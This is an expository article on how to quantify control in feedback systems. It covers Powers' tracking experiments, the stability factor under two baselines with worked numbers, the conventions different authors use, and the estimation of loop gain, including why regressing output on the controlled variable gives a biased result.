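# Measuring how strongly a variable is controlled: the stability factor, loop gain and disturbance correlations

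## What it means to measure control

In control theory, controlling a quantity means keeping it near a particular value by acting against whatever would change it. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room when the weather changes or more people come in. Someone drinking tea controls the path of the cup, which gets lighter with every sip. Both examples come from *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a textbook by the psychologist Richard Marken. A software agent may learn to control its position in a simulated corridor in much the same way.

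Measuring control means putting a number on how well a system controls a quantity, mainly by comparing how much the quantity would have varied without control with how much it did vary. The American control theorist William T. Powers (1926–2013) turned that comparison into a score, the stability factor, in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). Two other measures usually go with it. Loop gain is the factor by which a system and its surroundings multiply a deviation on one trip round the feedback loop. Correlations between the system's actions and the disturbances it works against show how closely the two match.

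### Powers' tracking task

The parts of a control loop are easiest to see in the apparatus that Powers used. A practised subject sits in front of a cathode-ray screen and holds a control stick that pivots near the elbow. On the screen a short horizontal bar of light, the cursor, moves up and down over a grid of stationary dots. The subject has to keep the cursor level with the centre row for 60 seconds. Meanwhile the computer generates a random number, smooths it so that it drifts slowly, and adds it to the cursor's position. The bandwidth of this drift is about 0.2 Hz, so its quickest sizeable swings take around five seconds. Nothing on the screen shows the random number itself. Sixty times a second the computer works out

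cursor = handle + disturbance

with both terms in units of distance on the screen.

The cursor's position is the controlled variable, the quantity that the subject keeps near a reference value, which here is the level of the centre row. The disturbance is any influence on the variable from outside the system under test, and the output is the system's own action, here the position of the handle. Both are measured in units of their effect on the cursor, so they add. If the disturbance is at +40 and the handle at −38, the cursor is at +2. Feedback is the path by which the output returns to the system as input. The hand moves the cursor, the eye follows the cursor, and what the eye sees guides the hand, all at the same time. The feedback is negative when the output reduces the deviation that prompted it. If the hand pushed the cursor further off, the feedback would be positive.

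Powers measured the reference value at the start of each run. He kept the disturbance at zero and recorded where the subject held the cursor, since people did not always choose the place he had in mind. In a second experiment he asked subjects to hold the cursor at "some other position" of their own choosing, and they did it as well as before. The subject therefore sets the reference value, and an observer has to find it by watching what the subject does. *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (Powers, 1995), a mailing list post, defines the reference value as the state toward which the system's actions keep returning the variable. An observer can only infer the signal inside the organism that sets this state.

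Tracking research usually scores performance by root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between cursor and target. This score can mislead when the player keeps the cursor somewhere other than on the target. In Marken's *Nature of Control* (2014), an online version of the task, the player can try holding the cursor about an inch to the right of the target, some 100 pixels away. The error score is then very poor although the control is very good. Variance avoids this problem. It is the average squared distance of a quantity's values from their own mean, so a cursor that stays put has a small variance wherever it stays.

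In a typical run with the centre row as the goal, the cursor strayed by only about 2% of full scale, and the trace of the handle was a mirror image of the disturbance. Correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise and fall together (up to +1) or move in opposite directions (down to −1), with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. For handle and disturbance it was very close to −1. The subjects had never seen the disturbance, and they could not have memorised it, because Powers gave every run a new random pattern after a critic suggested that people were memorising the regular sine waves he had used at first.

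### Why a steady variable proves little

Suppose the cursor drifts by 2 units over a run. If the disturbance alone would have moved it 50 units, something cancelled 48 of them, most likely the subject's hand on the stick. If the disturbance alone would have moved it 2 units, the subject need not have done anything. The cursor's record is the same in both cases, so measuring control requires comparing the effect the disturbance would have had on its own with the effect it did have.

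William James made a related point in 1890 with a parable that Marken retells in his textbook. Iron filings move to a magnet much as Romeo moves to Juliet, and anyone who only watches them arrive could credit both with a purpose. But the filings stop at a card placed in front of the magnet, while Romeo finds a way over a wall. A demonstration in Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* (2014) makes a similar point with three cars that trail a red one around a computer screen. One is following the red car, and the other two happen to be moving along the same path. Viewers can't tell which is the follower just by watching. When they drag the red car off course with the mouse, the follower goes after it and the other two continue along their path.

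People are poor at spotting a controlled variable even when it is in plain view. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, filmed two people holding pens in the opposite ends of a pair of knotted rubber bands. One moved a pen about. The other had been privately told to keep the knot over a dot on the whiteboard, which required equal and opposite movements. None of the 102 volunteers in the first study worked out the instruction. In an online study, 26 of 203 people who were new to the demonstration did, and many of the rest thought the second person was drawing something. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped, as 5 of 40 got the answer, against 4 of 39 told to watch the pen. A still knot is easy to overlook because it is remarkable only to someone with an idea of how far it would have moved if nobody were controlling it.

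A variable under tight control can also be mistaken for an uncontrolled one because it moves a great deal. Powers asked subjects to move the cursor up and down in a slow rhythm of their own throughout the run. With no disturbance, handle and cursor moved alike. Once the disturbance came on, the cursor kept its rhythm and the handle began to make large, irregular movements. Low variance indicates control only when the reference value stays fixed. When the reference moves, the investigator has to look at how far the cursor departs from the intended pattern.

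### The test for the controlled variable

Powers turned this reasoning into a procedure, the test for the controlled variable. The fullest version is in Powers' *The Nature of Robots* (1979), a series of articles for the computer hobbyists who read the magazine *BYTE*. In short form its nine steps are:

1. Choose a variable.
2. Disturb it directly, by different amounts and in different directions.
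3. Predict what the disturbances should do to it if no control system is at work.
4. Measure what they actually do.
5. If prediction and measurement agree, stop: there is no sign of control.
6. If the actual effect is much smaller, find out what opposes the disturbance, and check that the opposition varies systematically with it.
7. Look for the means by which the system senses the variable. Without one, control remains unproven.
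8. Block that sense. If the variable stays steady anyway, this was the wrong sensor.
9. If the variable has passed every step, it is under control, and the state in which it stays is its reference value.

Powers illustrated the steps with a life-sized statue. Someone pushes it and it barely tilts. An iron rod turns out to be bracing it from behind, so the prediction of a larger tilt was wrong because it left out the rod. If the base instead tilts west whenever someone pushes the statue east, by just enough to keep it upright, that looks much more like a control system. Wires from the motors under the base lead to a black box a few yards away, but it is still unclear what the box is sensing. A photocell near the statue only operates the floodlights. The relevant sensors are four strain gauges in the base, and the statue tips once the investigator disconnects them.

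A table of pushes and tilts could look much the same for the rod and for the motors. Calculation can therefore settle the middle of the procedure, which asks whether the actual effect is smaller than the predicted one, and by how much. Once somebody has found a candidate for the opposing action, calculation can also help with the next step, because a correlation will show whether the tilt of the base mirrors the push. But finding the base or the strain gauges requires knowing how the mechanism works and inspecting it, since no statistic on the statue's angle can identify them.

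The calculation is also only as accurate as the prediction it uses. In the tracking task the prediction is exact, because the experimenter wrote the rule that moves the cursor. Predicting the temperature of a house requires a model of how the house loses heat, and any error in the model causes an error in the score.

How much smaller does the effect have to be? In 1979 Powers asked for a "markedly" smaller one. By 1995 he was describing an effect at least ten times smaller than the prediction. That is a demanding bar, and it will shut out some real but clumsy control. There is a good reason for it all the same, which comes out in a harder version of the tracking task from the 1978 paper. Here the screen shows four cursors, each with its own independent disturbance, and the handle moves the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Subjects who pick one cursor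 can hold it still while the other three wander. They can also control something less obvious, such as the difference in height between the first cursor and the fourth. Write h for the handle and d₁ and d₄ for the two disturbances:

C₁ = d₁ + h and C₄ = d₄ − h

The two cursors are level when h = (d₄ − d₁)/2, and both then sit at (d₁ + d₄)/2. If the disturbances are independent and equally variable, keeping the cursors level halves the variance of each compared with leaving the handle at rest, even though the subject is controlling neither position. A beginner trying to hold the first cursor still, and doing it badly, could produce the same reduction. A halved variance is therefore consistent with both explanations, but a tenfold reduction is much harder to get by accident.

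The example also shows that the result depends heavily on which variable the investigator chooses to test. Powers counted at least 16 static aspects of the four-cursor display that a subject could control, though only one at a time, because the handle moves in only one dimension. An investigator who scored only the four separate positions would miss most of them.

### From one paper to three questions

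The stability factor began as a way to tell which of the four cursors a subject was controlling. Powers compared each cursor's observed variance with the variance expected without control, and suggested that the same statistic would be useful in natural surroundings, where many variables are open to disturbance and any of them might be under control. Marken credits the 1978 article in *Psychological Review* with starting his own experimental study of purpose. He and others have since used the approach within perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they perceive and that their movements are the means of doing so. The evidence from tracking is consistent but narrow. *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020) covers 13 studies with 53 participants in all, and notes that researchers have tried the model under a limited range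 of tracking conditions. Someone who doubts the theory can still use the test, since it requires no assumptions about what goes on inside the system.

Engineers usually know which variable their system controls and want to know how well it does so. Marken (2009) points out in *You Say You Had a Revolution* that psychologists must first ask whether there is a control system at all and what it controls. His example is a beaver building a dam, perhaps to silence the sound of running water. An experimenter could test this by playing the sound through a loudspeaker and seeing whether the beaver piles material around it until the noise dies down.

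These measures are used to judge whether a variable is controlled, how strongly, and whether it is controlled more strongly than another variable. For the beaver, we might compare the noise of the water with the depth of the pond. Noise is measured in decibels and depth in centimetres, but the ratio of expected to observed variance has no units, so the comparison is possible. It is fair only if the disturbances to noise and depth are about equally hard for the beaver to counteract. If the loudspeaker played a faint trickle and a flood filled the pond, the two scores would reflect the disturbances as much as the beaver's control.

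## Computing the stability factor

Powers' score is a simple function of the ratio between expected and observed variance. Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, the 1989 collection that reprints his 1978 article, gives the formula as

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

The observed variance can be measured directly from the recorded data. The expected variance, which is the variance the variable would have without control, has to be calculated, usually in one of two ways.

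If the two variances are equal, the ratio is 1 and S is 0, which means no control. If the variable varies less than expected, S is negative, and stronger control makes it more negative. If the variable varies more than expected, S is positive, which Powers took as a sign of positive feedback. The square root of a variance is the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread in the variable's own units, so 1 − S is the expected spread divided by the observed spread. With S = −4 the observed spread is one fifth of the expected spread, and with S = −9 it is one tenth.

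### One tracking run in numbers

Suppose someone does the cursor task for a minute, which gives 3,600 values each of handle and disturbance. In this invented run, the standard deviation is 100 for the disturbance and 98 for the handle, and their correlation is −0.99.

The usual way to get the observed variance is to calculate it from the recorded cursor positions. Here the three numbers above are enough, because the variance of a sum depends only on the two spreads and the correlation r:

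observed variance = σ_d² + σ_o² + 2r σ_d σ_o

where σ_d and σ_o are the standard deviations of disturbance and output. That gives 10,000 + 9,604 − 19,404 = 200. The cursor's own standard deviation is then about 14, although the disturbance and the hand each moved about seven times as much.

Powers calculated the expected variance by adding the contributions of handle and disturbance "in quadrature", which means adding the squares of their standard deviations. This is the formula above with r set to zero. The sum is 10,000 + 9,604 = 19,604, which is 98 times the observed variance. The square root of 98 is 9.9, so S = −8.9.

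In *Nature of Control*, Marken instead defines the expected variation as the amount the variable would have varied "if you had done nothing to control it". If the handle doesn't move, the cursor follows the disturbance, so the expected variance is 10,000. The ratio is then 50, its square root is 7.1, and S = −6.1.

The same minute of tracking gives a stability factor of −8.9 or −6.1, depending on the baseline, so any report of the factor needs to include the baseline.

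### What the two baselines assume

Powers chose the independent-action baseline, which describes an imaginary person who moves the handle as much as the real subject did, but without regard to the disturbance. It requires a record of the output in the same units as the disturbance. The assumption is odd in one respect, since a person who was not controlling the cursor would have no reason to move the handle that much. The real subject did so only because the disturbance kept pushing the cursor away.

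The do-nothing baseline is the variance expected if the person never touched the handle. Calculating it requires only the disturbance, so it is easier to use when the output is hard to record or express in the right units. It works poorly when a system acts a great deal but controls something else, because the system's actions then raise the variable's variance above the baseline and make S positive.

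The two scores have a fixed relation. If k is the output's standard deviation divided by the disturbance's, then

1 − S (independent action) = √(1 + k²) × (1 − S (do nothing))

A good controller has to match the disturbance almost exactly, so k is close to 1 and the square root is close to 1.4. In the invented run the square root is 1.40, which raises 7.07 to 9.9. When control is strong, Powers' baseline makes the reduction in spread look about 40% larger.

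When control is weak, the two baselines can give S opposite signs. Suppose a beginner moves the handle as much as the disturbance does, with a correlation of −0.4 between the two. The cursor's variance is then 1.2 times the disturbance's. On the do-nothing baseline S is +0.09, because the cursor would have been steadier if the beginner had left the handle alone. On the independent-action baseline S is −0.29, because equally large random movements would have made the cursor less steady. Both results are correct, since the do-nothing score measures whether the action helped and the independent-action score measures whether it tended to oppose the disturbance.

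The baselines also differ when there is no disturbance and the cursor moves exactly as the hand does. The independent-action baseline then gives S = 0 for any hand movement, and the do-nothing baseline gives S = 1 because the expected variance is zero. Neither value measures how well the person could control the cursor. Similarly, *Behavioral Control*, an online demonstration from 2014, limits its stability measure to variables that are being disturbed.

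### The four-cursor experiment

In the four-cursor task, where the handle moves odd and even cursors in opposite directions, Powers found that S was typically −4 to −9 for the cursor under control. For the other three cursors, S ranged from −1 to +1 on short runs and was close to 0 on ten-minute runs.

His baseline suits this experiment well because it gives a score of 0 to a cursor that nobody is controlling. Suppose the subject holds the first cursor perfectly still, so that the handle is always at −d₁. The second cursor is then at d₂ + d₁ and the third at d₃ − d₁. If all the disturbances are independent and have the same variance V, each of these cursors has a variance of 2V. The independent-action baseline for each is also 2V, one V from its own disturbance and one from the handle, so S is 0. The do-nothing baseline would be V, which would give these cursors an S of +0.29. That score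 would correctly describe the hand's effect on them, but it would be a confusing zero point for a test of which cursor the subject has chosen.

The scores for the uncontrolled cursors vary on short runs because the disturbances drift slowly. Over a single minute, d₁ and d₂ may happen to rise and fall together, and the handle, which is tracking d₁, will then seem to work with or against d₂. Over ten minutes these chance correlations mostly average out. Powers also converted his scores into odds, as long as one in billions, but those odds depend on how many independent observations a slowly varying record contains.

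A longer run doesn't always bring S back to 0, however. Keeping the first and fourth cursors level halves the variance of each, to V/2. The handle's variance is also V/2, so the independent-action baseline for the first cursor is V + V/2. This is 3 times the cursor's actual variance, which gives an S of −0.73. S is negative here as a side effect of controlling the gap between the two cursors, and it would be the same after an hour of tracking.

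The way to find the real controlled variable is to calculate the expected variance for every candidate, using the rule that links it to the handle. The gap between the first and fourth cursors is

C₁ − C₄ = d₁ − d₄ + 2h

The handle moves the two cursors in opposite directions, so its effect on the gap is doubled and its variance counts four times. The expected variance of the gap is V + V + 4 × V/2 = 4V. If the subject keeps the gap to a variance of V/25, the ratio is 100 and S is −9, which is clearly different from −0.73. An investigator who forgot the factor of 2 would get an expected variance of 2.5V and a score of −6.9, so an error in the physics of the task directly changes the result.

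### The range of possible values

When the output and the disturbance have the same spread, Powers' S depends on their correlation alone. Let σ be the standard deviation that they share. The expected variance is 2σ², and the observed variance is 2σ² + 2rσ², or 2σ²(1 + r). The 2σ² cancels out of the ratio, which leaves

S = 1 − 1/√(1 + r)

With r = −0.99, √(1 + r) is 0.1 and S is −9. The invented run gives −8.9 because the handle's spread is 98, not 100. With the do-nothing baseline, the expected variance is σ², and the same steps give S = 1 − 1/√(2(1 + r)).

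| Correlation of output with disturbance | S, independent-action baseline | S, do-nothing baseline |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.29 | +0.50 |
| +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.29 |
| −0.5 | −0.41 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.96 | −4.0 | −2.5 |
| −0.99 | −9.0 | −6.1 |
| −0.998 | −21 | −15 |

By this formula, Powers' scores of −4 to −9 correspond to correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. The table also shows that S changes rapidly as the correlation approaches −1. A change in correlation from −0.99 to −0.998, which would be invisible on most graphs, more than doubles the score. Differences between two very negative scores therefore matter less than their size suggests. Measurement noise also changes S. If a camera recorded the cursor in the invented run with random errors of standard deviation 10, the observed variance would rise from 200 to 300, and S would go from −8.9 to −7.1 with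 no change in the person's tracking.

The formula holds only when the output and the disturbance have equal spreads. Suppose the hand mirrors the disturbance with a correlation of −0.99 but moves only half as far. The cursor still moves about half as much as the disturbance alone would move it, and S on Powers' baseline is −1.2. The correlation shows whether the output has the right shape, but not whether it is large enough.

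S is at most 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, because the observed variance can't be more than twice the expected variance, σ_d² + σ_o². The observed variance is largest when output and disturbance are perfectly positively correlated, and it then equals (σ_d + σ_o)². This is never more than 2(σ_d² + σ_o²), since the difference is (σ_d − σ_o)², which can't be negative.

This makes the +1 that Powers reported for uncontrolled cursors impossible if he took the expected variance from the same run. By his description, he did, since he added the contributions of the "observed handle position and observed disturbances". With any baseline, S is exactly +1 only if the expected variance is zero or the observed variance is infinite. Using a long-run average for the expected variance could push S above 0.29 in a minute when the disturbance was unusually large, but reaching even +0.5 would require an observed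 variance four times the expected one.

"+1 to −1" was most likely a loose description of a band around zero. This reading is supported by the same article, in which Powers found correlations of 0 to 0.8 between the handle and an uncontrolled quantity or its disturbance. If correlations with the disturbance can range from −0.8 to +0.8, S should run from about −1.2 to +0.25, and the lower end is close to his −1. Anyone who repeats the experiment should expect a lopsided band, in which +0.2 is not a trivial departure from zero because S cannot exceed +0.29.

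Powers' later rule of thumb, that an effect should be at least ten times smaller than predicted, is also hard to meet if it refers to spread. In 1978 his practised subjects reduced the spread by a factor of 5 to 10 against the independent-action baseline. The factor is only about 3.5 to 7 against the do-nothing baseline, which is closer to what "predicted" means in the test for the controlled variable. If "ten times" refers to variance, the same subjects meet the rule, because they reduced the variance by a factor of about 12 to 50 against the do-nothing baseline.

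### When the reference value is unknown

The square of the root-mean-square error splits neatly into two parts:

(RMS error)² = variance + (mean − target)²

The variance part reflects how steadily the person holds the cursor. The other part reflects where they hold it.

Suppose a player does the off-target exercise in *Nature of Control*, holding the cursor 100 pixels to the right of the target as steadily as in the invented run. Taking one unit as one pixel, the variance is 200. The player's RMS error is √(200 + 10,000), or about 101, compared with √200, or about 14, for holding the cursor on the target equally steadily. If a player never touches the mouse, the cursor follows the disturbance, and the RMS error is 100 if the disturbance averages zero. By this measure, the skilled player does slightly worse than one who never touches the mouse.

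The stability factor on the do-nothing baseline is −6.1 in both positions, because adding 100 to every cursor position doesn't change the variance. The investigator doesn't need to know the reference value beforehand, and can estimate it afterwards from the mean of the record.

Because of the same property, S does not show whether the reference value is the one somebody wanted. A thermostat that holds a bedroom firmly at 12 °C when its owner has asked for 20 °C gets an excellent score. S is better than root-mean-square error for measuring whether a system is controlling anything, but worse for measuring whether it is doing the task it was given.

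A moving reference value can greatly lower the score. In Marken's *Mind Reading* (1983), a subject used a joystick that moved a square and a diamond on a screen at the same time, while a separate slow random disturbance acted on each symbol. The subject moved one symbol back and forth in any pattern they liked and switched to the other whenever a tone sounded. Marken calculated the ratio of expected to observed variance for the square over the whole ten-minute run, taking the expected variance as the sum of the joystick and disturbance variances, as Powers had done.

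The ratio rose and fell depending on which symbol the subject meant to move. For one subject, the readings just before each of the seven tones were 1.86, 1.14, 2.01, 0.96, 1.96, 0.73 and 1.62, with the high values occurring when the subject was moving the square. The other subject's readings alternated in the same way over a narrower range. An observer watching only the symbols could not tell which one the subject meant to move.

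These ratios are tiny next to the 98 of the invented run, and the reason is that the square was supposed to move. Suppose the subject controls it perfectly, making it follow an intended pattern with variance V_p while the disturbance has variance V_d. The joystick has to produce the pattern and cancel the disturbance as well, so its variance is V_p + V_d. The expected variance is V_p + 2V_d, the observed variance is V_p, and the ratio is

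1 + 2V_d/V_p

Perfect control would therefore give a ratio of 2, or an S of −0.41 in Powers' terms, if the intended pattern had twice the variance of the disturbance. An investigator who knows the intended pattern can solve this problem by subtracting it from the record before calculating the observed variance. In Marken's experiment nobody knew the pattern, so the score could show which symbol the subject was moving on purpose but not how well.

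Single readings are weaker evidence than the alternation. Marken set the cutoff at 1.2 after calculating that an uncontrolled square would exceed it 5% of the time. In a control condition, a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen, and one of the seven readings was 1.26. A regular rise and fall with every tone, in both subjects, is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Conventions and conversions

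Marken's 1983 paper credits Powers with the stability factor but defines it as the plain ratio of expected to observed variance, with no square root and no subtraction from 1. The name has lasted, and Marken still uses it in his textbook, but different authors have attached it to different formulas. In the notation R = expected variance / observed variance, these are the main ones:

| Measure | Formula | R from the measure | Value with no control | Invented run, do-nothing baseline | Invented run, independent-action baseline |
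|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers' S | 1 − √R | (1 − S)² | 0 | −6.1 | −8.9 |
| Ratio of variances | R | – | 1 | 50 | 98 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | √R | square it | 1 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Negative logarithm of observed over expected variance | ln R | eˣ for a value x | 0 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Share of variance removed | 1 − 1/R | 1/(1 − share) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The third column applies to any published score whose formula and baseline are clear. A score on one baseline can be compared with a score on the other by converting it to R and then multiplying or dividing by 1 + k².

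The on-screen stability score in *Nature of Control* is a ratio of expected to observed "variation", which could mean either variance or standard deviation. The invented run would score 50 using variances and 7.1 using standard deviations. Variance is more likely, because Marken defined the ratio that way in 1983. The same ambiguity affects the sheepdog game in *Behavioral Control*, where the player has to keep a stray sheep near the herd and a stability above 2 is a sign of good control. That threshold corresponds to an S of −0.41 if the ratio uses variances and −1 if it uses standard deviations. Both indicate much weaker control than Powers' −4 to −9, but the game is a harder test, since the herd moves and the sheep has shifting preferences of its own.

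A logarithmic score also depends on the base. The 3.9 in the table is a natural logarithm, and in base 10 the same run scores 1.7. The share of variance removed has the opposite problem to Powers' S, because all strong control scores within a narrow range just below 1. Systems that cut the variance 50-fold and 100-fold score 0.98 and 0.99.

The most dangerous difference is in the signs. In Powers' version, a negative number means control and a positive one means the system is making matters worse. The share of variance removed, which some demonstrations also call the "stability factor" or S, uses the opposite signs. A reported "stability of 0.98" could therefore mean excellent control if it is a share of variance removed, almost no control if it is a ratio, or a severe loss of stability if it is on Powers' scale.

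## Estimating loop gain

Loop gain measures how hard the system pushed to get the result that the stability factor measures. *DEMO2* (Powers, 1990), a teaching program with a manual, simulates a person doing the cursor task and lets the user press a key to disconnect the simulated hand from the cursor. With a loop gain of 50 and the hand disconnected, an error of 30 units drives the hand towards 1,500 units, 50 times as far as it needs to go. With the hand connected, a disturbance of 30 units moves the hand only 29.4 units, because by then the cursor is almost back in place.

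Investigators usually can't open a living subject's control loop without changing the task, so they have to estimate the gain from records of the intact loop, in which the hand never moves much further than the disturbance requires. Several reasonable-looking methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of more than sixty on the same record.

### What the loop leaves over

In 1978 Powers started from two equations, one for the behaving system and one for its surroundings. The first gives the output as a function of the input, and the second gives the input as the sum of the effects of the output and the disturbance. He rewrote both in terms of departures from the undisturbed state. U is the change in output per unit change of input, V is the change in input per unit change of output, and their product UV is his loop gain. UV is negative when the feedback is negative, so G in this report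 is −UV.

For the cursor task, let c be the cursor's distance from where it sits without a disturbance, and let o be the handle's departure from its undisturbed position. Output is in units of its effect on the cursor, so V is 1 and the equations are

o = −G c

c = o + d

Putting the first into the second gives c = −G c + d, and therefore

c = d / (1 + G) and o = −G d / (1 + G)

The remaining deviation is the disturbance divided by (1 + G), where G is the loop gain. A gain of 30 leaves 1/31 of the disturbance, or about 3%. A gain of 1 leaves half, because the hand's movement reduces the error that drives it. With a disturbance of +25, the output settles at −12.5. This surprises many people. When the program asks its user to guess a good gain while the loop is still open, 1 seems right because it gives an output of −25, which would exactly cancel the disturbance.

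This is a steady-state result. It assumes that the loop settles quickly compared with the disturbance, so that every moment is close to equilibrium.

The link to the stability factor follows directly. On the do-nothing baseline the expected standard deviation is σ_d, and without noise the observed one is σ_d/(1 + G). Their ratio is 1 + G, so

S = 1 − (1 + G) = −G

If the expected variance includes only the disturbance's variance, a noiseless loop with a gain G of 6 has a stability factor S of exactly −6. Powers' independent-action baseline also includes the handle's variance, so S = 1 − √((1 + G)² + G²), which is −8.2 for the same loop.

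Powers sorted systems into three types by their loop gain:

- **Type Z** has zero gain, either because the system does nothing or because its output never reaches its input. Behaviour is then the end of a simple chain that starts with the stimulus. Powers thought an organism could not meet this condition in any normal circumstance, because what it does nearly always changes what it senses.
- **Type P** has positive feedback. In his sign, a UV of 0.5 doubles the effect of a disturbance on the input, 0.9 multiplies it by 10 and 0.99 by 100. At 1 or above the system runs away and the algebra gives meaningless answers. Powers expected such systems to be rare in nature, since useful amplification exists only in a narrow range next to instability. In the present notation G lies between −1 and 0, and S on the do-nothing baseline lies between 0 and 1.
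- **Type N** has negative feedback, with G anywhere above zero. When G is very large the output cancels the disturbance almost completely, and Powers called this an ideal N system.

High loop gain is hard to measure because the data depend so little on its exact value. Powers altered the cursor task so that the handle had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre, which made the loop gain change with the handle's position even if the subject's own responses stayed the same. The cursor still strayed by only about 2% of full scale, and most subjects noticed no difference. The plot of handle position against disturbance followed the inverse of the curve Powers had programmed, so it showed how the handle worked but almost nothing about the subject.

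### Three estimates from one run

In the invented run, the variances are 10,000 for the disturbance, 9,604 for the handle and 200 for the cursor. The estimates also require covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the covariance of handle and disturbance is −0.99 × 98 × 100 = −9,702. The cursor is the sum of handle and disturbance, so its covariance with the disturbance is 10,000 − 9,702 = 298, and its covariance with the handle is 9,604 − 9,702 = −98.

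| Method | Steady-state relation | Calculation | Estimate of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | σ_d/σ_c = 1 + G | √(10,000/200) − 1 | 6.1 |
| Slope of output on disturbance | slope = −G/(1 + G) | slope −0.970; 0.9702/0.0298 | 33 |
| Slope of output on controlled variable | slope = −G | 98/200 | 0.5 |

The third method plots the person's response against the cursor and reads off the slope, which here makes a skilled tracker look barely able to track. The method is tempting because it takes the first of Powers' equations literally, treating the person as responding to the cursor.

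The first two estimates differ because they respond differently to the cursor's remaining movement. With a gain of 33, the disturbance should still move the cursor by about 3% of its own size, giving a standard deviation of 3 units and a variance of 9. The observed variance is 200, so only about 4% of it is disturbance left uncancelled in steady state. The other 96% comes from the subject's tremor, misjudged positions and late corrections. This extra variance lowers the gain estimated from the variance ratio, but has little effect on the slope on the disturbance, because in a long record it has no consistent relation to the disturbance's current value.

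The second estimate is sensitive to small errors in the slope when the gain is high, because the slope can't go beyond −1 and all high gains give slopes close to it. A slope of −0.96 means a gain of 24, and −0.98 means 49. The precision of the slope depends on the length of the record and the speed of the disturbance. Calibration matters just as much. If the handle's scale reads 2% too large, the slope in the invented run becomes −0.990 and the estimated gain jumps to 95.

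### Why regressing output on the controlled variable fails

The third estimate goes wrong because the cursor is partly the hand's own doing. Let n be the part of the handle's movement that is not a response to the cursor, so that

o = −G c + n

c = (d + n) / (1 + G)

The second line shows the trouble, since n appears in the cursor as well. A regression assumes that the unexplained part of the output is unrelated to the variable doing the explaining, and here the loop guarantees that the two are related. If n is independent of d, working through the variances gives

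estimated gain = G − (1 + G) × σ_n² / (σ_d² + σ_n²)

The fraction at the end is the share of the cursor's variance that comes from the subject's noise. In the invented run it is 0.956, so the method gives 32.6 − 33.6 × 0.956, which is the 0.5 in the table. If noise made up only a tenth of the variance, the method would give 29. If noise made up all of it, the method would give −1 for any subject. The hand alone would then determine the cursor's position, and the regression would recover the apparatus's link from hand to cursor with its sign reversed. An analyst could mistake this result for positive feedback.

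Aviation researchers met the same problem when they tried to measure how pilots respond to an error on a display. Frostell (1971), in *A Comparison of Pilot Describing Function Measurement Techniques*, derived the general form of the bias, in which the estimate tends to minus the inverse of the aircraft's response as the pilot's noise comes to dominate. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) still describes these feedback-induced correlations as one of the field's central problems.

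The cure is to bring in something from outside the loop. Multiply every term of the equation for o by the disturbance and average over the record:

cov(o, d) = −G cov(c, d) + cov(n, d)

The last term is zero on average, because the computer generated the disturbance without reference to anything the subject did. So

G = −cov(o, d) / cov(c, d) = 9,702 / 298 = 33

Statisticians call a quantity used in this way an instrumental variable. It has to move the cursor and be uncorrelated with the noise. Since c = o + d, the ratio gives the same estimate here as the slope on the disturbance, but it is safer in practice. If the cursor is recorded separately, a 2% error in the handle's scale changes the ratio estimate by only 2%, from 32.6 to 33.2, while the same error would triple the estimate from the slope.

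Frostell proved that the corresponding ratio is exact for a linear pilot with added noise. Engineers still use the idea to identify a machine already running under feedback. Ordinary least squares can be biased in that setting, so *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) adds a known random signal to the machine's input and uses it as the instrument. The guarantee weakens when the loop is not linear. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) fits the response of the whole loop to an outside signal, and the bias becomes much smaller but doesn't disappear.

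The method also assumes that the person can detect the disturbance only through its effect on the controlled variable. Someone who could see the disturbance directly could cancel it without feedback, and the calculated loop gain would then be too high. Elkind (1956), in *Characteristics of Simple Manual Control Systems*, faced this problem in tasks where the subject sees the target as well as the error. He suggested adding a second, small, independent signal to the error and measuring the response to that signal.

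The biased method sometimes causes very little error with real people. Frostell wanted to use it because it took about a third less time on an IBM 7094 computer, and he tested it on existing simulator records from six subjects under six conditions. Its results were very close to those of the sound method throughout. But he compared the methods separately at 25 frequencies, and the random inputs were strong enough to swamp the pilots' noise. A single regression over a whole record lacks this protection, because it mixes in tremor and late corrections at every speed.

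Allowing for the pilot's reaction time can also reduce bias. Wingrove (1971), in *Comparison of Methods for Identifying Pilot Describing Functions from Closed-Loop Operating Records*, compared the pilot's output with what the display had shown one reaction time earlier. Noise in the output can't have affected the earlier display, unless the noise lasts long enough to span the delay. Wingrove tested this on simulated pilots whose true responses were known. With a moderate outside disturbance, the estimates were close to the true responses. With no disturbance, they could be well off, drifting towards the inverse of the controlled system as the formula predicts. The method with the fewest free parameters, whose form matched the simulated pilot's, consistently had the least bias, but an investigator studying a real person seldom knows the right form in advance.

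### Two gains from the same subjects

Powers' results contain the same disagreement as the invented run. For most practised subjects, the simulation that best fitted the data had a gain of at least 30, and he thought it might be much larger. The same article reports S between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor. Solving 1 − √((1 + G)² + G²) = S for these two values gives gains of only 3 and 6.6.

Elkind's data show two sources of such a gap. In one of his conditions, the subject saw only the error, as in Powers' task, and the input varied at up to 0.24 cycles per second. The remaining error had 2.3% of the input's variance, which implies a gain of 5.6. The gain he fitted to the same condition was about 38 (27 to 53 within his stated tolerance). Nearly half of the error variance came from movements faster than any in the input, so that part can't have been input the subject failed to follow.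 The fitted gain also applied only to the slowest drifts, and the gain fell off above about 0.05 cycles per second.

The variance-based gain describes how far the variable typically strays, whatever the cause, so it is the one to use for judging whether the tea will spill. The covariance-based gain describes how strongly the system resists an outside push. Suppose the experimenter adds an extra, slowly applied push of 50 units to the invented run. With the covariance-based gain of 33, the predicted shift in the cursor's average position is about 1.5 units, while its spread stays at 14. Using the variance-based gain of 6 would greatly overestimate the shift, at 7 units. The regression of output on the cursor gives neither measure unless the noise is small.

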